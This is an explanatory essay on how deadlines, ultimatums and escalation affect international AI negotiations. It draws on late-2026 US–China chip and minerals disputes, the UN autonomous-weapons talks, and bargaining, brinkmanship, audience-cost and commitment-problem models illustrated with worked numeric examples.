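# Deadlines, Ultimatums and Escalation in International AI Negotiations

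## What ultimatums, deadlines and escalation mean in talks about AI

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips for training AI models. Three days later President Donald Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, with the two countries' trade truce due to lapse on 10 January 2027. Beijing called the new rule economic coercion, while the Republican chair of the House committee on China called it proof that America was serious about closing loopholes, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

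Governments now negotiate over the dangers of the most capable AI systems, the trade in chips and the minerals used to make them, and weapons that select their own targets. The governments with the most at stake also compete in the technology, so their competitive moves affect the talks even when nobody intends them to. Negotiators in these conditions often use time pressure. Sometimes a deadline leads two sides to settle when they might otherwise have haggled for years, but sometimes the pressure frightens or insults the other side, which retaliates and leaves both worse off than before the talks. Telling these cases apart requires some care with terms that officials and journalists use loosely.

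### The terms

An ultimatum is a demand with a time limit and a threat of consequences if the other side refuses. The November chip rule contained something close to an ultimatum for companies. The Business Times reports that data centres outside the US supplying large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain American licences or face export restrictions later. The rule was not an ultimatum to Beijing, because it contained no demand on the Chinese government and no deadline for it to act.

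The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory of threats during the Cold War, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why some threats need a deadline. A deterrent threat ("do not invade") can stand for decades, because the other state complies by doing nothing. A threat meant to make a state do or undo something, which Schelling called compellent, needs a date, because otherwise the state can keep promising to comply later. Compellent threats are also harder to obey without humiliation, because everyone can see the state comply.

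A deadline is a date after which something lapses, such as an offer, a truce, a mandate to negotiate or an opportunity. It doesn't need a threat behind it. The best-known date in the talks on autonomous weapons was barely a deadline by this definition. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. States missed that date, but Guterres had no offer of his own to withdraw when they did.

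Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. A government that threatens a tariff decides whether to impose it, knows roughly what it will cost and can remove it later. In a brinkmanship crisis, neither government has that control. If their warships manoeuvre close together, for example, a nervous captain may start a fight that neither government ordered. Most of the US–China dispute over chips and tariffs is therefore a more ordinary, reversible kind of coercion. AI brinkmanship would look more like a government cutting short the safety testing of a dangerous system, making sure its rival knows, and offering to slow down only if the rival slows down first.

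Breakdown is the end of talks without agreement, and escalation may or may not follow. The distinction matters because much of what researchers know about time pressure comes from bargaining experiments in which two people who fail to agree go home with less money. Such an experiment can show that a time limit causes breakdown, but not that it causes retaliation if the participants had no means of retaliating.

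An escalation spiral is a series of hostile moves in which each side responds to the other's last move and sees its own as defensive. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". She was describing a series of measures by one government, which may start a spiral but is not yet one.

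### Three kinds of deadline

Deadlines differ most in who can move them.

When one side imposes a deadline, as with the 90-day licence period, only that side can extend it, and the other has to guess whether it will. Extending the deadline makes the next one look less firm. But if the side that set it had hoped the threat would be enough, enforcing it means taking a step that side wanted to avoid.

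When both sides agree a deadline, they can easily move it together, and they often do. The US–China trade truce, which the two leaders reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, was due to expire on 10 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that it would continue until 10 January, but he did not commit to a broader agreement by then, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China put its half of the extension into effect on 9 November, AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports. An agreed deadline that everyone expects to slip puts little pressure on the parties to reach a deal, but for the same reason it is fairly safe.

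How safe it is to let a deadline pass depends on what happens if nobody acts. Under this truce the restrictions return, because each government only suspended its own measures for a fixed time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the American agency that writes export rules, suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies until 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). That is 17 days after the truce lapses on 10 January. If the two sides let the truce lapse, Beijing would still have a little time to use its decision about minerals as leverage.

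Events set the remaining kind of deadline, and neither side can extend it by agreement. Elections and terms of office are familiar examples with known dates. An expected gain in AI capability is much harder to handle because nobody knows when it will come. Suppose officials in one country believe that within two years their laboratories will have a system that gives a decisive advantage in cyber operations. A limit they might accept today will then look like a bad deal, so their rival, if it believes the same forecast, has two years to get them to agree to one. But each government has its own estimate, keeps much of it secret, and has reasons to distort what it tells the other.

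When a deadline depends on AI progress, governments can try to move it by changing how fast the technology develops. Supporters of export controls on chips, for example, hope that a country with less computing power will reach a given capability later. A rule that looks like a trade measure can therefore change how much time the other side thinks it has left to negotiate about something else.

### Jervis's two models

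Whether pressure helps depends partly on what the other side wants. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two accounts of this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and most later arguments about firmness and provocation derive from them.

In the spiral model, both sides act mainly out of fear. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each arms for its own safety, and most of what makes one state safer makes its neighbour less safe. A government that arms knows its own motives are defensive and tends to assume its neighbour knows this too. So when the neighbour arms in reply, the government sees no innocent explanation and concludes that the neighbour must have hostile aims. It arms further, and the neighbour reasons the same way, though neither wanted a conflict. The usual example is the summer of 1914, though historians still argue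 over how well it fits.

In the deterrence model, one side actually wants to change the status quo at the other's expense, and it probes to find out how much it can get. Small disputes matter more than they seem to, because the probing state uses them to judge whether its opponent will fight over large ones. The danger is looking weak, and the usual example is Munich in 1938, where Britain and France conceded part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler and he went on to take more.

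Put side by side, the models give opposite advice about the same act.

| | The rival acts from fear (spiral model) | The rival acts from ambition (deterrence model) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a threat | It retaliates, and takes the threat as proof of hostile intent | It backs off |
| Answer with a concession | It relaxes and may offer something in return | It asks for more |

The chip rule puts Beijing in this uncomfortable position. If Washington acted because it fears what the Chinese military might do with advanced AI, cutting off minerals would confirm that fear and bring more controls. But if Washington wants to hold China down and is testing how much Beijing will tolerate, restraint would invite another rule. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, described Beijing's worry in nearly these terms, as a possible move from "strategic stability to strategic containment", quoted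 in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

Jervis thought that people who argue about firmness are mostly arguing about the rival's intentions, whether or not they notice. Each model fits only some rivals, and a frightened state is hard to tell from an ambitious one because they do many of the same things, such as arming, hoarding and restricting exports. A government that has already made up its mind can also interpret almost any reply as support for its view. If it believes in firmness, it can take retaliation as proof that the rival is aggressive and restraint as proof that firmness works.

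Restraint should calm a frightened rival and embolden an ambitious one, so in principle it can test which kind a rival is, but the result is hard to interpret. Voice of America reports that China extended its minerals suspension on 24 November and that Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods the next day. The tariff plan covered America's major trading partners, and officials had very probably prepared it before they knew what Beijing would do about minerals. The sequence is therefore very weak evidence for the deterrence model, though its supporters will see the tariff as punishment for a concession.

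Both models also treat a state as if it had one intention, a simplification that matters in this case. Trump said that one side in a dispute between his Treasury and Commerce departments wanted to be friendly with China, that the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. A rival trying to work out which column of the table it is in may therefore be facing both intentions.

### Four marks of a spiral

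Because motives are hard to see, it helps to look for signs in what governments do. Four signs are useful, and Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey* shows three of them fairly clearly in the 2025 trade war.

In an escalation spiral, each government responds to the other's last measure and bases the size or target of its response on it. In April 2025, for example, China met a 34% American tariff with a 34% tariff of its own, and both then climbed to 125%. Two governments are not in a spiral if they happen to pass hostile measures around the same time, each for domestic reasons.

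Shorter intervals between moves can be a sign of escalation. The exchanges of early 2025 were about a month apart in February and March, and then several took place in April. This sign is not conclusive, because legal procedure also affects the pace. A president can announce a tariff in a sentence, while an export rule may take months to draft, so a switch from one to the other can be mistaken for a change in hostility.

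A dispute can escalate by spreading to new issues, as when the quarrel over tariffs drew in rare earths, then software and aircraft parts. Negotiators also widen an agenda to find trades that suit both sides, so adding issues counts as escalation here only when governments do it to put pressure on the other side.

Channels of communication close when officials cancel meetings, recall envoys or stop answering. This is the most serious of the four forms of escalation because it removes the means of stopping the others. It is also the only one that was not clearly present in the 2025 US-China trade war. Delegations met in Geneva in May and agreed to a 90-day pause, which lowered American tariffs from 145% to 30% and Chinese tariffs from 125% to 10%.

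No single mark is enough to identify a spiral of moves. All four together show that one is under way, but they don't settle which of Jervis's models applies. A state resisting a real aggressor will also retaliate move for move, so the marks can't show whether both sides entered the spiral out of fear. By these marks, the events of November 2026 fell short of a spiral. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the chip rule but had not reimposed its minerals ban by 26 November, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

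### Who negotiates what

Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks of AI after Xi's visit to the US in September 2026. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise nearly match. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to HeadTopics, people familiar with the discussions told reporters in mid-November that the channel was not yet working. Diplomats would call such a channel a confidence-building measure, meaning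 a modest step, such as a hotline or a duty to notify, that lowers the risk that one side misreads the other without limiting what anyone can build.

The Shenzhen meeting added a statement of principle, which the two sides described differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported Xi's more general wish that AI remain under human control. Both versions appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

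The bargaining over chips and minerals is older and harder. The US controls advanced chips and the machines that make them, China controls much of the supply of several critical minerals, and each side licenses, bans or suspends in response to the other. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng have handled both the truce and the plans for the incident channel, though the trade bargaining formally has little to do with AI safety. The Commerce Department said that Bessent's Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the November chip rule, so his Chinese counterparts could hardly treat it as the work of another part of the government.

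Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In an interview with Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls that a UN human rights expert raised the issue in 2013 and the talks began in 2014. On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Seven countries had proposed negotiations on firm rules. Activists blamed Russia and the US, among others, for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A deadline works differently under consensus, because a state that prefers no rules need only wait for it to pass.

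No comprehensive treaty limiting the development of AI was publicly known to be under negotiation in late November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for AI risks. He wanted the framework within a year, and he proposed compatible national approaches rather than one set of world rules. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Trump did say after Shenzhen that he and Xi would work together on reasonable AI rules, in an interview covered by The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. That statement of intent could lead to an agreement, but in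 September the only date the two governments publicly set for their AI dialogue was the month of its next meeting.

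## Models of bargaining against a deadline

Two negotiators who know everything relevant about each other should settle on the first day, without needing a deadline. Suppose two governments are dividing something worth 100 today, 90 next month and nothing after that. The first makes an offer today, and if the second rejects it, the second makes a final offer next month. The first would accept almost anything then, because the alternative is nothing, so the second can get nearly 90 by waiting. The first knows this, so it offers the second 90 today and keeps the 10 that a delay would destroy, and the second accepts.

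In backward induction, economists start with the last round and reason back to the present. This method predicts instant agreement, but real bargainers delay, as the Columbia economist Cole Wittbrodt notes at the start of *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2026), which presents his model of delay. At least one assumption must be wrong, and economists have tried to find out which, mostly by changing one at a time in the models below.

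### Private information

Delay makes more sense when one side knows something the other doesn't. A buyer who badly wants a good has reason to hide their eagerness, and the seller can find out only by starting with a high price and lowering it. Eager buyers accept early, while the rest wait for a lower price.

Secrecy alone isn't quite enough to delay a deal. If the seller can cut the price whenever she likes, even eager buyers wait for the cuts, so she makes them almost at once. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that such deals happen in "the twinkle of an eye". According to Wittbrodt, later models supported his claim for patient bargainers when the uninformed side makes the offers.

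In 2013 the economists William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz added a deadline to a model in which a seller lowers her price over time. She can't cut the price again at the deadline, so her last offer is a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer, and she is willing to hold out until then. In their model, some deals close gradually as the price falls, and a cluster closes right at the deadline. Researchers have also seen this clustering, called the deadline effect, among people bargaining for money.

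Their most useful result for diplomacy is that the worse the outcome of missing the deadline, the more often the parties agree, and the larger the share of agreements reached at the last moment. A simple example with only the final offer shows why. The buyer privately values the good at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the seller has no use for it. If failure leaves both with nothing, the seller's best price is 50, and half of all possible buyers accept.

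In a version of the model where failure is milder, each side still gets a quarter of the good's value without a deal, perhaps because a later round of talks recovers something. The buyer now accepts only if the price leaves him more than that quarter. The seller lowers her price to 45, but because she also gets something if talks fail, she doesn't lower it enough to offset the buyer's higher threshold. Only buyers who value the good above 60 accept, so the share of negotiations that end in a deal falls from 50% to 40%.

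Making failure harsher can produce more agreement but leave the two sides worse off overall. In this example, their combined expected payoff is 37.5 when failure is harsh and 41 when it is mild, because harsh failure still hurts both sides in the half of cases that end without agreement. In Fuchs and Skrzypacz's full model, harsher prospects can also raise the total, though they found this for deadlines of intermediate length. A government that threatened much higher tariffs from 10 January to try to force a broader deal before the trade truce lapses would be accepting the same trade-off, a better chance of a deal in exchange for a worse outcome if talks fail.

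### Bound by rejected offers

Delay can also arise when neither side has private information. *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993) shows that if a player who has turned down an offer can never accept a worse one, sufficiently patient players reach no agreement until the deadline. This assumption suits an envoy better than someone bargaining for himself. *Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) points out that a representative would have trouble explaining to his principal why he took less than he had already refused.

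In their version, past refusals bind only the seller, who can't accept less than the best offer he has already refused. The buyer makes all the offers until the last round, when a coin toss decides who makes the final one. If the seller wins the toss, he takes everything. If the buyer wins, she has to match the best offer he has refused.

Suppose the buyer offers 60% in the round before last, and waiting one round reduces the value by 5%. If the seller refuses, he has an even chance of getting 100% or 60%. That averages 80%, or 76% after the loss from waiting, which is more than the 60% on offer. By the same calculation, he refuses anything below about 90%. The buyer could offer that much and keep about 10%, but if she offers nothing serious, she has an even chance of taking everything in the last round, which is worth 47.5% to her now. She therefore makes empty offers, and they both wait.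 Diplomats often complain that a rival has "pocketed" a concession and asked for more. In this model, the fear of having an offer pocketed is enough to prevent serious offers.

Few real commitments are absolute, and Calabuig and colleagues let the seller back down from his if he accepts a penalty. Delay disappears if he can abandon a large enough part of his position. For example, if he loses another point to embarrassment for each point he gives up, he has to be able to give up at least half. This is a fair argument for making proposals privately, because an envoy can more easily return to an offer that nobody at home heard him refuse. A second interested buyer can also end the delay in their model, because she expects to get nothing in the last round and so bids seriously early on. Neither Washington nor Beijing has another party that could replace the other in this way.

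A deadline can delay agreement even without a fixed date. *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2004) models a deadline that has some chance of arriving after each refusal. A deadline set by AI progress is closer to this than to a fixed date, because nobody can predict when it will arrive. When commitments were hard to revoke, sufficiently patient buyers still made no serious offers, however small the chance of the deadline arriving. When commitments were easy to revoke, both immediate agreement and delay were possible. But players in the model always get one last offer after the deadline arrives, and a government whose rival has just gained a decisive capability might not get one.

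In an ultimatum, one party chooses the deadline. There are conflicting results on whether this leads to an efficient deal. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, found that when bargainers can build a reputation for stubbornness, giving one of them the option to impose a deadline leads to a single, efficient deal. In *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines*, the bargaining itself determines both the deadline and how much value is lost after it, and very patient players always reach an inefficient result despite having complete information. The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether a self-imposed deadline helps.

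### Threats that leave something to chance

In the models so far, bargainers who fail to agree lose only the deal or part of its value. Thomas Schelling asked how a state could bargain with a threat so terrible that it would never choose to carry it out. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his story of two climbers roped together near the edge of a crevasse, each trying to make the other give way. "Do as I ask or I'll jump" isn't believable, because both would die. But a climber can keep stepping closer to the edge, where the ground is slippery and he might fall without ever deciding to.

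Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. It is the logic behind brinkmanship. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023) treats the 1962 crisis as a game of chicken played in real time and describes the tactic as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The state has to give up control over whether the disaster happens while keeping control over how likely it is, which is hard.

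A small example shows why the tactic can work and how it goes wrong. Prevailing is worth 10 to either side, a compromise 2, an uneventful stalemate 0 and disaster −90. Each side can have the compromise if it wants it, though in a real crisis a cautious side might get less, which would make standing firm more tempting. If neither side yields, disaster follows with probability *r*.

Suppose one side thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will yield. Standing firm then brings 10 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 a stalemate that carries the risk of disaster:

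0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−90*r*) = 6 − 36*r*

This exceeds 2, the value of the compromise, as long as *r* is below about 11%. Now suppose *r* is 10% and both sides hold the same belief. Given that belief, each side calculates that standing firm is worth 2.4, so both sensibly stand firm. Since neither yields, both beliefs were wrong, and each side's true expected value is −9, from a 10% chance of −90.

If the risk had been slightly higher, at 12%, standing firm would have looked worth only about 1.7, and both sides would have taken the compromise. This is the argument for brinkmanship, and it depends heavily on how confident the rival is.

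| Chance a side gives its rival of yielding | Risk of disaster below which it stands firm |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 11.1% |
| 70% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 33.3% |

A side that becomes 80% sure the other will give in, rather than 60%, will run three times the risk. A deadline can have this effect on both sides at once, if each becomes convinced that the other will give in during the final hours. The danger also grows with time, so a 10% weekly risk of disaster rises to about 34% over a four-week standoff. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model of deterrence in which conventional forces affect how long a war lasts, and therefore how likely it is to turn nuclear by accident.

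Brinkmanship works only if *r* is a real risk. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among security scholars, notes that brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and how often leaders lose control of events is in dispute. If they almost never do, a rival can ignore the threat. With AI, nobody can measure the risk. A government that cut safety testing short to pressure a rival would have little idea whether it had created a risk of 1% or 30%, so it couldn't deliberately stay on the right side of any threshold in the table.

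### Audience costs

A leader can also make a threat believable by making it politically damaging to withdraw. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that each side can win by outlasting the other. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down from a public threat incurs an audience cost, which is a political penalty at home. This cost grows as the confrontation goes on, making retreat harder and the threat more credible.

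*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) sets out the simplest case, in which neither leader is stubborn by nature and both know it. Suppose war would leave each country worse off by 20, and the public's penalty for backing down grows by 4 a week for one leader and by 2 a week for the other. After five weeks the first leader would rather fight than retreat, while the second would reach that point only after ten. The second leader can foresee this and concedes on the first day, so the leader with the less forgiving public wins the dispute.

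The result is much less reassuring when neither leader knows how determined the other is. If both make public threats before they find out, they can reach a point where neither will back down, and they fight a war that neither wanted at the outset. Two governments that issue ultimatums in front of their own publics run this risk even if each ultimatum would have worked on its own.

Audience costs can even hurt the leader who seems to have the advantage. In the second part of his model, Özyurt includes some leaders who never back down, and others can imitate them. The leader whose audience costs rise more slowly is then more likely to quit at any given moment, so if he hasn't quit, his rival has more reason to think he never will. He therefore builds a reputation for resolve faster, which can outweigh the advantage his rival gets from faster-rising audience costs when the prize is small compared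 with the cost of war, or when both sides already thought stubbornness likely.

Leaders also have to weigh the embarrassment of backing down against what they gain from it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates audience costs from a model of repeated disputes, argues that a country will accept a large audience cost only if it expects the resulting peace to last. A two-month extension of a trade truce is a small gain for a leader who has to justify a visible retreat to the public.

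The main objection to the theory is empirical. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided committing themselves and preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left open when and how they would respond. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case of a threat creating a commitment the leader didn't already have. Leaders who did issue clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already, and some wanted a justification for attacking. If that holds generally, an ultimatum is better evidence that a leader has already decided to fight than that the threat has committed the leader to fighting.

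A vague threat is also easier to back down from, because the leader can say that the rival's action wasn't the one he had warned about, or that a token sanction fulfilled the threat. The public may not mind much if he does back down. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Where leaders did suffer politically for backing down, the public had usually wanted a hard line before anyone made a threat.

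Survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz, however, support the existence of audience costs. Respondents disapproved of hypothetical leaders who made threats and backed down, even after Tomz allowed for their views on the policy. But a survey tells respondents plainly that the leader backed down, whereas real leaders can obscure it. Another experiment that Snyder and Borghard describe found that audience costs shrink sharply when a president can point to new information. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders only make threats they expect to succeed, so the costs that matter most are never observed. That may be partly true, but leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can study what happens to them. On balance, audience costs seem real but avoidable, and leaders work hard to avoid them.

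### Unsure whether this is the last round

In the textbook model, an ultimatum works because the side receiving the last offer knows it is the last. Wittbrodt removes that knowledge in a model where one side, the proposer, offers one of two possible deals in each round. The other side can accept or refuse, but it can't adjust its answer to how many rounds remain. He calls this absentmindedness, but it doesn't require anyone to forget the date. A negotiating committee with a fixed mandate behaves the same way if the mandate lists the deals it may accept and has no separate rule for the final day.

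A responder that does not know whether the current round is the last can credibly refuse a bad offer even at the last minute, because it believes a better offer may follow. The proposer knows this and may concede to avoid losing the deal.

Three patterns of behaviour are stable when the players are patient. In the first, the proposer insists on its preferred deal and gets it at once, as in the textbook model. In the second, the proposer offers the responder's preferred deal at once because it expects any other offer to fail. In the third, the proposer insists on its preferred deal until the last round and then sometimes gives way, while the responder accepts the deal it likes less only some of the time.

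To illustrate this last pattern, suppose there are two rounds, waiting does not reduce a deal's value, and each side values its own preferred deal at 10 and the other's at 6. The responder then accepts the worse deal 60% of the time. In the final round, the proposer insists about 45% of the time and otherwise concedes. About 7% of negotiations collapse. The responder expects roughly 6.4, compared with 6 in the textbook case, and the proposer expects 8.4, compared with 10. The responder therefore gains less from its rigidity than the proposer loses.

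The effect weakens when the proposer can offer small sweeteners, because the proposer gives up less by improving the offer slightly today than by making a large concession at the end. Wittbrodt finds that in the standard version of that game, the parties agree immediately if waiting has any disadvantage. The original model fits a yes-or-no question, such as whether inspectors may enter a data centre, better than it fits tariff rates, which are easy to adjust by a point or two.

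Wittbrodt doesn't model deadlines that the parties can extend, but his reasoning suggests that easy extensions might protect both sides from last-minute ultimatums. After the extension of the US–China truce to 10 January, an official in Beijing who receives a "final" American offer on 9 January has good reason to doubt that it is final, and so to refuse it. But if one government has privately decided not to extend again, its rival will treat that deadline like the previous ones and may refuse an offer it would have accepted had it known.

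The model also suggests one way the rival might learn that the deadline is real. In the pattern with delay, the proposer makes the generous offer only in the last round, so the offer shows that time has run out. An unexpectedly good offer just before a truce expires might therefore be better evidence of a real deadline than any number of statements. This is a guess about diplomacy drawn from a very simple game, and a government could make a generous offer for many other reasons.

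### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players dividing one prize. Real talks cover several issues, which changes a deadline's effect. Suppose one government values a concession on chips at 8 and one on minerals at 2, and the other government has the opposite values. Both get 5 if they split each issue evenly, but 8 if each takes the issue it values more. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) distinguishes talks that settle all issues as a package from talks that handle them separately, in parallel or one after another. Only a package lets the two governments make this trade directly, but a package takes longer to assemble, so a short deadline may push negotiators towards the worse deal.

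The modeled bargainers also disagree only about who gets what. Governments negotiating over AI disagree partly because they have different information about how dangerous the systems are. Some of the time they spend talking is useful, because they may learn enough to agree. A deadline that would prevent pointless haggling could also cut this learning short.

Governments are also divided, but the models mostly treat each one as a single person. The envoy in Fershtman and Seidmann's model and Wittbrodt's committee are partial exceptions, though their principals still have one consistent goal. Trump's Treasury and Commerce departments are at odds over China, so a threat from one may be a move against the other, and Beijing has to guess whether it is. Beijing may guess wrong because, as Snyder and Borghard note from research in psychology, people tend to see an opponent as more united than it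 is. The models also don't explain the commitment problem, in which governments may reject a deal that both prefer because neither trusts the other to keep it later.

Finally, these models leave out anger. They assume that a threat changes what the other side expects to happen, but not how much it values a given settlement. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) presents evidence that this assumption is wrong. People judge settlements partly by whether they seem fair, so a leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two sides split a disputed good equally. When a foreign leader uses warlike language, the same compromise starts to look imposed from abroad, and the leader at home has more to gain politically from fighting. In Fearon's model, a public threat makes it harder for the leader who issued it to back down, and Trager's evidence suggests that it also makes it harder for the leader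 who received it to give in.

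## Why a shift in AI power makes agreement harder

Two governments can understand each other perfectly, want to avoid a fight, and still fail to agree if one of them expects to become much stronger. They face a commitment problem because no court or police force will hold the rising state to a promise to be fair once it is stronger.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, who also modelled audience costs, explained why rational governments might still go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might fail to reach one. They may hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, as in the bargaining models with private information. Or they may agree on every fact and still be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

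In this second case, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects an invasion. In Jervis's spiral model, by contrast, states misread each other's intentions. Reassurance about intentions should calm a spiral, but it does little here because neither state has misread the other.

### A worked example

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 today and 400 over the years that follow. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war costs each of them 20. The declining state would win today with a probability of 50%, but with a probability of only 20% once its rival has grown stronger. Fighting today is worth 230 to it:

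0.5 × (100 + 400) − 20 = 230

If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole 100 today. Later, the rival only has to leave it as much as it could get by fighting at that point:

0.2 × 400 − 20 = 60

Peace is therefore worth at most 160 to the declining state, and no concession today can close the gap. Both states would be better off sharing everything equally for good, which would give each 250. But after the shift, the rising state could break that deal and demand 340 of the remaining 400, and the declining state would have to accept.

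In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) used a looser limit on what the rising state can promise. The rising state will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, which is 300 after the shift, so it might leave its rival as much as 100. That brings the value of peace to 200, still less than 230. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, the rising state's prospects in a war improve by 70, from 230 to 300, while peace saves the two sides only 40.

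The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the 500 arrives in five instalments of 100, and the declining state's chance of winning falls to 20% in four equal steps.

| Instalment | Chance of winning a war | Value of fighting now | Concession that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 230 | 80 |
| 2 | 42.5% | 150 | 65 |
| 3 | 35% | 85 | 50 |
| 4 | 27.5% | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

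When power shifts in steps, the declining state would get 230 from war today. Its rival can match that with a concession of 80, because the declining state could still fight for 150 next time. The same holds at every later step, so the declining state never gains by fighting, and its rival never has to hand over more than it has. When the whole shift comes at once, the first concession would have to be 170, but the rival has only an instalment of 100 to give.

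The example also assumes that war is not very destructive. If each side lost 150 by fighting, war would be worth only 100 to the declining state today, and the rival could match that immediately. The US and China both have nuclear weapons, so they could lose far more in a war than they stood to gain. The commitment problem alone is therefore unlikely to make either of them start one. It is a more plausible reason for less destructive moves. Powell applies the same logic to coups and to politicians who insulate a policy from their successors. An export control that slows a rival's access to chips is milder but similar, because it protects a state's position while the state still holds it.

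Fearon concluded that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914, but that it probably didn't cause the war by itself. They feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans after it had grown stronger. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

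### A deadline nobody can extend

An expected breakthrough in AI can be the power shift in Fearon's argument. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies that argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

A state that expects to fall behind after an AI breakthrough can bargain from its present strength only until the breakthrough happens. Negotiators can't postpone the breakthrough, so extending an ordinary deadline may make matters worse. Two more months of talks do the rising state little harm but use up time that the declining state can't get back. The declining state may insist on a hard deadline because it is in a weak position, though this will look like aggression to the other side.

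In Fearon's model, the states agree about which of them is rising, but governments competing in AI may not. Beijing may fear that American laboratories will reach superintelligence first, while Washington fears that Chinese laboratories will catch up if they get enough chips. Both governments would then feel short of time.

According to Fearon, one solution is for the rising state to limit the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something like this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. With AI, the rising state might cap its computing power or share a capability, and its rival would need a way to verify this.

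Chips complicate this because they are both something to bargain over and a source of future bargaining power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Powell shows that a concession has to change the military balance abruptly to cause this kind of breakdown. In his model, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, fighting becomes certain only if the concession raises the other side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

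Most chip sales probably fall well short of that. A licence for a few thousand older chips would shift power that much only if the extra computing power carried the buyer over some threshold, and nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it is.

### Would the lead be lasting, visible and decisive?

The fall from 50% to 20% was an assumption, and the public evidence for anything like it is thin.

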